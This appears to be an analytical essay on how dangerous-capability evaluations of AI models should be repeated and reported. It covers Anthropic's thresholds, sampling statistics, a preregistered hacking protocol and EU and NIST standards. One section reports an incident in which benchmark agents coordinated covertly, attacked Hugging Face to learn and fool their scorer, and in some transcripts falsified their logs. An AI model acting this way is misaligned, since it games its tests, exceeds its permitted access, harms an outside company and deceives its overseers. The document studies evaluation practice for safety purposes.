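| Automated AI research | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to automation | Present ability, observation or expectation |

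No threshold specifies a success rate or a number of runs. The company writes that it can't yet say in detail which evaluations will determine whether it has crossed a threshold. Its first policy, from 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 it replaced them with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model is sufficiently far from the thresholds, partly because predefined tests might miss emerging risks. Under that rule a company has to argue that the capability is absent, which is difficult to establish, and a lack of successes isn't enough by itself.

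Claude Opus 4 was an early test of this approach. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4*, the company couldn't rule out in 2025 that the model gave enough help with weapons to require its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. It applied those safeguards without establishing that the model did. In the terms of the worked example, the evidence was above the company's line for action but below any standard for a demonstration.

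The consequences of crossing a threshold have since changed. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone. For automated AI research, its own plans include ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of AI development and outside review of heavily redacted risk reports. A low standard of evidence is easier to defend for these measures than for a halt to development, which would harm the company far more if the alarm were false.

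A policy can also set a definite success rate. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer, which METR doesn't present as its ideal. It sets a cyberattack threshold at 50% reliability on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. This threshold is easy to test, but a model that succeeds 30% of the time would fall below it, even though an attacker with ten independent tries would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The template also requires strong protection against theft of the weights before the developer builds a model that reaches the threshold. Since the developer can't test the model before building it, it has to act on a forecast.

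### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic relied on a forecast in November 2026. Its policy counts progress as doubled if one year brings as much as two years would have at the baseline pace. If the baseline is a ninefold gain per year, for example, doubling means roughly an 81-fold gain. The pace must be double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

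*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of what Anthropic told investors about this threshold before it sold shares to the public. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

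In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner sees no contradiction, since the card covers only Mythos 5.2 while the filing covers the expected course of Anthropic's research as a whole. Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic's judgement of the model, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

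Zinner reports METR's calculation that Anthropic's unredacted August risk report implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Probably nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so anyone who waited for a clear observation might not have got one until the true figure was well past the threshold.

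The argument about timing is most convincing here. A benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, and the filing acknowledges that much of the company's evidence consists of such lagging indicators. If faster research speeds up the next round, each month of waiting is riskier than the last.

But the argument about outside checks is also strongest here. The filing doesn't identify the future models, and it gives neither a date nor the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects from them. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from communicating. Anthropic explained that it didn't want to release information that could speed up other developers. Nobody can rerun a forecast, but Anthropic could record a range and a date with an independent body, which could later report a false alarm if the expected acceleration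 didn't appear.

### Close calls in biology

Anthropic's biology thresholds don't mention expectation, so each new model requires a judgement about what it can do now. The company calls the level for known weapons CB-1 and the level for novel weapons CB-2. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. According to its Transparency Hub, it treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same way, with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse. "Treated" is a useful word here because a company can apply the safeguards without claiming that anyone has demonstrated the danger.

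Anthropic has been less certain in its judgements about CB-2. When it released Mythos 5 in June, it decided that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the same conclusion "with some uncertainty", and the company kept the existing biological safeguards on the public version.

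In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed CB-2 either. Part of the evidence was an exercise in which teams used the model on two research problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario believed they couldn't have finished within the allowed 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

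The time saved and the low feasibility scores support different conclusions. CB-2 is about replacing experts who would know that a plan won't work, and a model can speed up a project greatly without doing that. The feasibility scores are therefore the more relevant evidence, and Anthropic's verdict seems reasonable. The time saved is also only an estimate, since measuring it would require comparable teams working without the model.

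Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but asks what higher number would have changed it. Fisher's method requires an answer before the experiment. If nobody has specified what result would count as crossing CB-2, a company can judge each small improvement not quite enough, and repeating the exercise won't make the procedure more likely to detect the capability. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would detect a sudden jump in advance.

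By the rule in the worked example, an evaluator who is unsure about CB-2 might already have enough reason to act. For Anthropic, the verdict may make less practical difference than it seems, because the company could carry out much of its plan for CB-2 while still believing that the model was probably below the threshold. The plan is to apply protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share recommendations with policymakers.

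### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, nobody had the option of waiting for a planned test. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. The figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the benchmark. The agents' main motive for the attack seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could fool it.

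The attack is about as strong as evidence can be that the capability exists, but it gives very little information about how often agents would succeed. Seven hundred agents took part, but they shared discoveries and divided up the work, so the episode is statistically closer to a single event than to 700 independent runs. It also doesn't establish what one of these agents could do alone, since METR found that the group reached milestones its members couldn't have reached by themselves.

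People acted on this one event without requiring a second. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work on its premises for six days while its own investigation was still under way. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, which probably include this one. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last.

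Even so, a rerun would have been useful. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators of such incidents to be able to run all the models involved and reproduce their behaviour in similar situations. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. Those experiments would help to explain why the agents attacked and how likely other agents are to do the same, which the surviving evidence can't fully establish. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, too much for three people to read, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, the agents had falsified small parts of the log.

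A company can run those experiments in a sealed copy of the environment, with a dummy target in place of Hugging Face. Before it has the results, it can make sure that its agents can't reach one another or anyone else's servers.

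## What repeated elicitation has to look like

Anyone who repeats an evaluation has to decide what to keep the same. Suppose a model has taken over one simulated company network in one run out of ten. An evaluator could give it the same network again, try it on other networks, change the model's scaffold, or ask another organisation to test it on networks of its own. All of these repeat the evaluation in some sense, but they support different claims.

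### Four levels of repetition

The easiest repetition is a fresh run of the same task with the same set-up, so that only the random draws and small differences in the servers change. Fresh runs measure the success rate on that one task and show whether the first success was luck. But the model could succeed every time because the network's designers left an administrator's password in a readable file, and that success might not carry over to other networks.

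Testing a model on new tasks of the same kind supports a claim about small company networks in general. It also helps rule out explanations that rerunning the same task can't. In the earlier example, a task had a 5% chance of a flaw that lets any model pass, and ten successes on that task couldn't rule the flaw out. If ten people each build a network separately, and each network has that 5% chance of a flaw, a model with no skill will pass five or more of the ten in only about one in 16,000 evaluations. This calculation fails if one person builds all ten networks from the same template, because the networks may then share the flaw.

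Testing with new prompts and scaffolds helps to separate what the model can do from what one set-up elicited. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by reliability researchers to draft guidance on benchmarks, reports that agents often cope well with real server failures but can fail when someone rewords an instruction. If a model succeeds with only one prompt, the evaluator should check whether that prompt contains a hint. If the prompt contains no hint, the capability may still be dangerous, because an attacker can copy the prompt. New set-ups matter most when an evaluator claims that a model lacks a capability, because the set-ups already tried may have failed to elicit it.

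A new team can catch problems that the first team is less likely to notice, such as a lenient grader, an unrecorded hint or a habit of publishing only the good results. To do this, it needs its own tasks and grader. If it runs the first team's code on the same networks, it can check that the instructions are complete and the published figures are honest, but the password file will still be on those networks.

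| What the evaluator adds | Claim it supports | Explanations it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh runs of one task | A success rate on that task in that set-up | Luck |
| New tasks of the same kind | A success rate for that kind of task | A memorised solution, or a flaw in one task |
| New set-ups | What the model can do under other conditions | A hint in one prompt, or a failure due to poor elicitation |
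| A new team with its own tasks and grader | That other people can produce the result | A faulty grader, unrecorded help or selective reporting |

### Models that look alike on a few samples

Many evaluators sample each task only once or a few times. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) tested what this can hide by giving four models about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a benchmark that tests whether models respond safely to risky requests. With three samples per prompt at temperature zero, three of the models failed about 7% to 11% of the time. For 82% of prompt-model pairs, none of the three samples failed.

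Broadwater then took 20 to 100 samples per prompt, depending on the temperature. Some models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two in how often they failed, and the ranking of the models changed.

The change in ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds. The paper doesn't give figures for it, and the two tests differed in more than the number of samples. The benchmark gave some answers half marks, while the later test counted each answer as either a failure or not. The later test also included higher temperatures. In addition, the study measured how safely models respond, not what they are able to do.

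A larger study, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026), gave two small models 5,694 AIR-BENCH prompts, first with five samples per prompt and then, in a separate test, with 150. Qwen 2.5 7B's overall rate of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the rate stayed at 0.63% while the number of prompts rose from 84 to 290.

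Broadwater concluded in the earlier paper that testing with few samples systematically underestimates risk. The later figures support a narrower conclusion. Sampling each of several thousand prompts a few times can give a good estimate of the average rate, but it misses many of the prompts on which the model can fail.

The same arithmetic applies to hacking tasks, with successes in place of failures. A model that solves a task in 2% of its runs has a 10% chance of solving it at least once in five runs and a 95% chance in 150. More samples also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. In Broadwater and Broadwater's study, the automatic grader agreed with a human on 80% of 200 sampled answers, and one wrong verdict in 150 was enough to add a prompt to the list of newly discovered failures, so some of those failures are probably grading errors.

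Repeated sampling can also erase one model's advantage over another. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model on 507 business tasks in five areas, before and after further training with rewards. On single attempts, the trained version was better in every area, by between 4 and 14.5 percentage points. When a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, the difference was no longer significant, and with 20 attempts the two versions scored almost the same. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve. An attacker who can try 20 times would therefore gain little from it, though it would help an office that wants the right answer the first time.

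### Why 200 runs can count as 36

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how good a model is at hacking in general. She gives it 20 tasks, runs each one ten times, and sees 100 successes in 200 runs. If the model solved ten of the tasks every time and never solved the other ten, the reruns added nothing to what she knew after one run of each, so she has 20 pieces of evidence about hacking tasks. If every task had a success rate of 50%, a rerun would be as informative as a new task, and she would have 200 pieces of evidence.

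Most evaluations fall between these extremes. Statisticians describe the position with a correlation, ρ, which measures how alike two runs of the same task tend to be. In the notation used earlier, τ² measures how much success rates differ between tasks and v measures how much runs of the same task differ, so

ρ = τ² / (τ² + v)

For n tasks with m runs each, Milletarì and Kundu's variance formula then gives

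effective number of runs = mn / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

This is the number of single runs, each on a different task, that would measure the model's average success rate equally well. With 20 tasks, ten runs of each and ρ = 0.5, it is 200 / 5.5, or about 36.

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective runs if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 105 | 36 |
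| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 183 | 40 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 182 | 133 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Rerunning the same tasks can't raise the effective number of independent runs above n/ρ, which is 40 for 20 tasks with ρ = 0.5. The evaluator would learn more by replacing reruns with new tasks, if she can get them.

Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the mistake with a simulation of 20 tasks, each run 20 times. They drew the tasks' success rates at random from 0 to 100%, and the average result was 48%. An analyst who treated the 400 runs as independent would report a 95% interval of about 43% to 53%. The correct interval is about 34% to 63%, because the 400 runs provided only as much information as about 47 independent runs.

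Tasks can resemble each other too. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) discusses reading tests that ask several questions about the same passage. Treating each passage as a cluster accounts for this and can more than triple the standard error. If the standard error triples, 900 questions give only as much precision as 100 unrelated ones. Twenty hacking tasks that all involve the same web software would raise the same problem.

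Reruns are still just as useful for a claim about one task. But ten runs on The Last Ones are very little evidence about other networks, even if the model succeeds every time.

### Mixed models

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical method that handles both kinds of variation. It distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of that kind that the benchmark might have included. Reruns alone can precisely estimate only benchmark accuracy.

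Their method is the generalised linear mixed model. A simple version for tasks that a model either passes or fails is

log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = a_j + b_i

where p_ij is the probability that model j succeeds on task i. The term a_j represents the ability of the model, and b_i represents how easy the task is. The statistician estimates a separate ability for each model but treats the values of b_i as random draws from a bell curve, whose width she estimates from the data. The method is "mixed" because it combines these fixed and random parts.

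For example, a model with a = −1 succeeds 27% of the time on a typical task, where b = 0. It succeeds 73% of the time on an easy task with b = 2, and only 5% of the time on a hard one with b = −2. If the tasks in a benchmark vary this much, the bell curve will be wide, and so will the interval for generalized accuracy unless there are many tasks.

Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 language models and three question-and-answer benchmarks. The method gave correct estimates of generalized accuracy, with narrower intervals than simpler methods. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the work, adds that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In each of those pairs, one model was better on the benchmark questions, but that wasn't enough to show it would be better on similar ones.

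The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST gives the example of two sets of questions, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. A group of models averaged about 83% on both. The models answered each table question more consistently, but their results varied more from one table question to another. Rerunning the table questions would therefore add less information about new questions of the same kind than rerunning the logic questions would.

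An evaluator of dangerous capabilities could use the difficulty estimates to look for bad tasks. If a weak model solves a task that stronger models rarely solve, it may have memorised the answer or found a shortcut.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, including the shape of the bell curve. A benchmark with many short questions gives an evaluator some way to check them. With only five simulated networks, she can learn little about the curve's shape, so her interval would depend heavily on what she assumed. If she can get a few dozen networks, a simpler option is to do one run on each and count the successes. If the networks are independent draws from the kind she wants to test, the count follows the same formula as the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, even if some networks are much easier than others.

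### A protocol for one claim about hacking

The protocol below combines Fisher's criterion with the methods described so far. It isn't an existing standard, and the results in the example are invented. An evaluator has seen a model take over a single simulated network in one of ten runs, and she wants to know whether it can take over small company networks in general.

She first writes down the claim that, with a particular scaffold and up to 100 million tokens per run, the model takes over small, undefended company networks in more than 5% of runs, on average across such networks. Her null hypothesis is that the average rate is exactly 5%. She considers a rate of 30% serious enough that she wants to be almost sure of detecting it. She registers all this before the test. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,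 lists preregistration as best practice. The network has ten members, including Britain, the United States and the EU.

Next, she tunes the elicitation on separate tasks. She has 30 networks, whose designers worked independently, and she sets aside six at random for trying out prompts, tools and scaffolds. She can rerun these six as often as she likes, but she doesn't look at how the model does on the other 24. The International Network counts tuning on the same data that provides the final result among the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation.

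The guide suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning, a few for first experiments and 20% to 30% for the final test. This split would suit a benchmark with thousands of questions, but here it would leave at most nine networks for the final test. With nine, the evaluator would need three successes for a significant result, and she would detect a model with a 30% success rate only 54% of the time. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. When tasks are scarce, most of them should go to the final test.

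She then freezes the set-up and records the exact model version, the prompt, the scaffold's code, the tools, the token limit and whether the developer's safeguards are on. She also records which company's servers run the model, because the International Network warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. If she changes any of these after the test begins, she has to start again with new networks.

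She chose the number of runs with a power calculation like the earlier ones. She plans one run on each of the 24 networks and will count four or more successes as significant. A model with an average success rate of 5% would reach that threshold only 3% of the time, and a model with a rate of 30% would reach it 96% of the time. Eight runs on each of three networks would also make 24, but with ρ = 0.5 they would provide only about as much information as five independent runs.

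She also fixes the stopping rule by committing to all 24 runs. Stopping at the fourth success wouldn't affect the verdict, since no later failure can undo it, but it would inflate her estimate of the success rate.

The test includes two comparisons. In the first, an older model that nobody expects to succeed attempts the same 24 networks. If it does well, the networks are probably too easy or contain shortcuts. In the second, a positive control, a script carries out a known attack on each network, and then a model with a record of completing similar attacks attempts the networks with the same scaffold.

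During the test, she keeps a log of every run, including any that crash. She labels each log with the run's purpose, so that nobody can later mistake a tuning run for a test run or exclude a test run by calling it a rehearsal.

Suppose the new model succeeds on eight of the 24 networks and the older model on one. The evaluator reads the transcripts of all nine successes and finds that on one network both models used a password that a designer had left in a file by mistake. Under a rule she wrote beforehand, such shortcuts count as failures for every model, which leaves the new model with seven successes and the older one with none. She checks the failures just as carefully for refusals and server faults.

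Seven successes are well above the threshold of four. A model with an average rate of 5% would do that well about once in 8,000 evaluations. The 95% interval for the new model's average rate is 13% to 51%, so she can claim that the rate is above 5% but not that it is above 30%.

The older model helps her interpret the result, because both models attempted the same networks. Anthropic recommends analysing such results in pairs, which removes differences in difficulty from the comparison. The two models' results differed on seven networks, and the new model did better on all seven. If the models were equally good, a split this one-sided, in either direction, would happen only 1.6% of the time.

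Finally, another team repeats the work with the same frozen set-up, but builds its own 24 networks and writes its own grader. If the true average rate were 5%, both teams would see four or more successes only about once in 1,100 repetitions of the whole exercise. The second team has a 95% chance of a significant result if the true rate is near the first team's 29%.

The second team could fail to get a significant result even if the first team was right. If the true rate is 13%, near the bottom of the first interval, a second evaluation of the same size has less than a 40% chance of reaching significance. The teams should therefore pool their runs and look for differences between their networks before anyone withdraws the claim. It would be more worrying if the second team saw no successes at all, because with a true rate of 13% that would happen only about 4% of the time.

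AISI estimates that a full run costs $85, so 24 runs each for the new model, the older one and the control would cost $6,120. Designing 30 realistic networks would take much more work than the runs and may cost more, and AISI itself has only a few ranges. An evaluator who has three networks can still use most of this protocol, but her claim has to be about those three.

### When runs are too expensive

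If even 24 runs are too many, the evaluator can plan to stop as soon as the verdict is certain. A model with a 30% success rate reaches its fourth success after about 13 runs on average, so she would often save nearly half the runs. The simple estimate of the success rate would then no longer be valid, and she would need a method that corrects for the early stop if she wanted to estimate it.

She can also concentrate the reruns on the prompts most likely to produce a failure. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the results of the first five samples to predict which prompts with no failures so far would produce one later. When they took extra samples only from the top tenth of those prompts, they found 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for Gemma, compared with the 10% expected from choosing at random. For Qwen, choosing the prompts most similar to ones that had already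 failed worked almost as well.

An evaluator of hacking skills could likewise rerun the unsolved tasks that most resemble the solved ones. This is a good way to look for a first success, but the results can't be used to estimate an average success rate, because she chose tasks that seemed more likely to be solved.

Several organisations could also share the work. Four of them could carry out the test in the example if each contributed six networks and six runs. They would have to agree on one protocol, including the threshold and the set-up, and publish every result. If each organisation decides for itself whether its six runs were interesting enough to report, the selective reporting described earlier will return.

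When each run costs $20,000, even these measures may not be enough. The evaluator can describe the result as an existence claim and publish the transcript without estimating a success rate. She can sometimes also repeat just the hardest stage, such as the industrial part of Cooling Tower.

### When the model is withdrawn or updated

A developer may withdraw a model before anyone has repeated the evaluation. It can let an evaluator run the model again if it keeps the weights, but if nobody has them, any claim about the model's success rate must rest on the existing runs.

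Evaluators can preserve the rest of the evaluation. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the part of the EU's voluntary code that covers the most advanced models, asks developers to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. It doesn't ask them to keep the model in working order. An evaluator who wants her result to be repeatable should therefore save the tasks, scaffold, grader and full logs, and ask the developer how long it will keep the version she tested.

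With those materials, she can run the same procedure on the model's successor. A success would show that the tasks are possible and that the procedure can detect the skill, though it wouldn't prove that the old model had it. If the old model had failed, its failure would then be stronger evidence that it lacked the skill, provided the set-up suited both models equally well.

A provider may also change how it runs a model without renaming it, for example by storing the weights with less precision to save memory, and this can lower the model's performance. The International Network advises evaluators to compare early results with published ones and to investigate large differences. An evaluator could also keep a few practice tasks with known success rates and rerun them before each session. If the model's success rate on one of them has fallen from nine in ten to two in ten, she should find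 out why before she continues.

### What published standards ask for

The EU's code comes closest to requiring repetition. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories. Appendix 3 of the safety chapter commits them to evaluations with internal validity (the results are accurate in the test setting), external validity (the results are a fair guide to behaviour outside it) and reproducibility (other researchers can obtain the same results).

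The Code of Practice leaves open how a developer shows this. Its glossary lists statistical power, large enough samples and rerunning an evaluation several times under different conditions as ways to show internal validity, but introduces them with "e.g.". Under the glossary, a list after the word "including" is a minimum, but no such rule applies to examples. A developer could therefore argue that it had met the standard in some other way.

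Reproduction by an independent third party is also only one example of how to show reproducibility. A developer can instead give the EU's AI Office enough of its data, code and methods, or rely on publicly available tools. The definition of reproducibility refers to using the same input data, code and conditions, so even a successful reproduction could repeat a flaw in the tasks.

Appendix 3 of the Code of Practice is firmer about resources. Evaluation teams must have enough computing power for reruns and enough time, with at least 20 business days given as appropriate for most risks. Their elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could do. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already considered safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. But the external evaluators don't have to repeat the developer's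 findings. A developer could report a success in biology while the outside team tested something else about the same risk, and both would have done what the Code asks.

The three requirements closely match a proposal in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper by Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024). That paper also includes a fourth requirement, portability, which means different organisations can easily run the same evaluation on their own equipment. Appendix 3 doesn't list portability as a requirement. Without it, reproduction may be possible but too laborious for anyone to attempt.

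American guidance is less demanding. In January 2026, NIST published NIST AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices described in its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft treats the number of trials per test item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and use five runs per task themselves. They also want NIST to warn that single-run results shouldn't be presented "as establishing reliable capability".

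That warning is right for a claim about reliability, but five runs won't settle whether a model is dangerous. A model with a 10% success rate on a task would fail all five runs 59% of the time. The Princeton group mainly wants to know whether a business can trust an agent, and running each of hundreds of tasks five times can show how consistent the agent is.

The International Network gives the most practical advice on repetition. It tells evaluators to run multiple trials per item, use a power calculation where possible to choose the number of items, report uncertainty, keep full logs and search transcripts for shortcuts. It doesn't ask for another team to repeat the evaluation. Its guide is mainly about automated question-and-answer tests and doesn't cover the interpretation of results. For tests of agents, which include most of the hacking evaluations discussed here, it refers readers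 to other documents, including METR's *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations*.

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers what a developer discloses about chemical and biological benchmarks. Its checklist includes the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, the elicitation methods and the exact model version. It also includes what results would have shown the developer's conclusion to be false, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. McCaslin and colleagues cite Fisher's 1935 book in support of careful design and openness, but not for his rule about isolated experiments. They state that STREAM addresses the quality of the reporting, not the evaluation, so a developer that fully reported a single run could apparently still score well.

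| Document | Repeated runs | Reporting | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | One suggested way to show internal validity | Detailed records for the AI Office on request | One suggested way to show reproducibility |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | A setting to balance against cost | Voluntary advice on sharing details and data | Not required |
| International Network | Recommended | Recommended, with full logs | Not requested |
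| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | Not required | Number of runs and uncertainty | Not required |

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had disclosed about elicitation. Anthropic reported the best of five attempts for one virology test, OpenAI used pass@12 for hacking tasks, and Google DeepMind gave its model 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests. The comparison listed "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Even the three companies that reported repeated attempts used them largely to find the best a model could do, rather than to measure how often it would succeed.

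Compulsory replication carries a security risk. A set-up that reliably brings out a dangerous capability is also a set of instructions for an attacker, and every team that receives it could leak it. To address a similar problem with publication, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. A developer could similarly ask one trusted team to replicate the result with tasks it builds itself, and to publish its run counts but not its prompts.

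A small change to the Code of Practice could accommodate this, because the Code already provides for outside evaluators to have access, time and computing power. Those evaluators could be asked to choose the one or two results, whether successes or failures, that the developer's safety decision depends on most, and to repeat them with their own tasks and graders.
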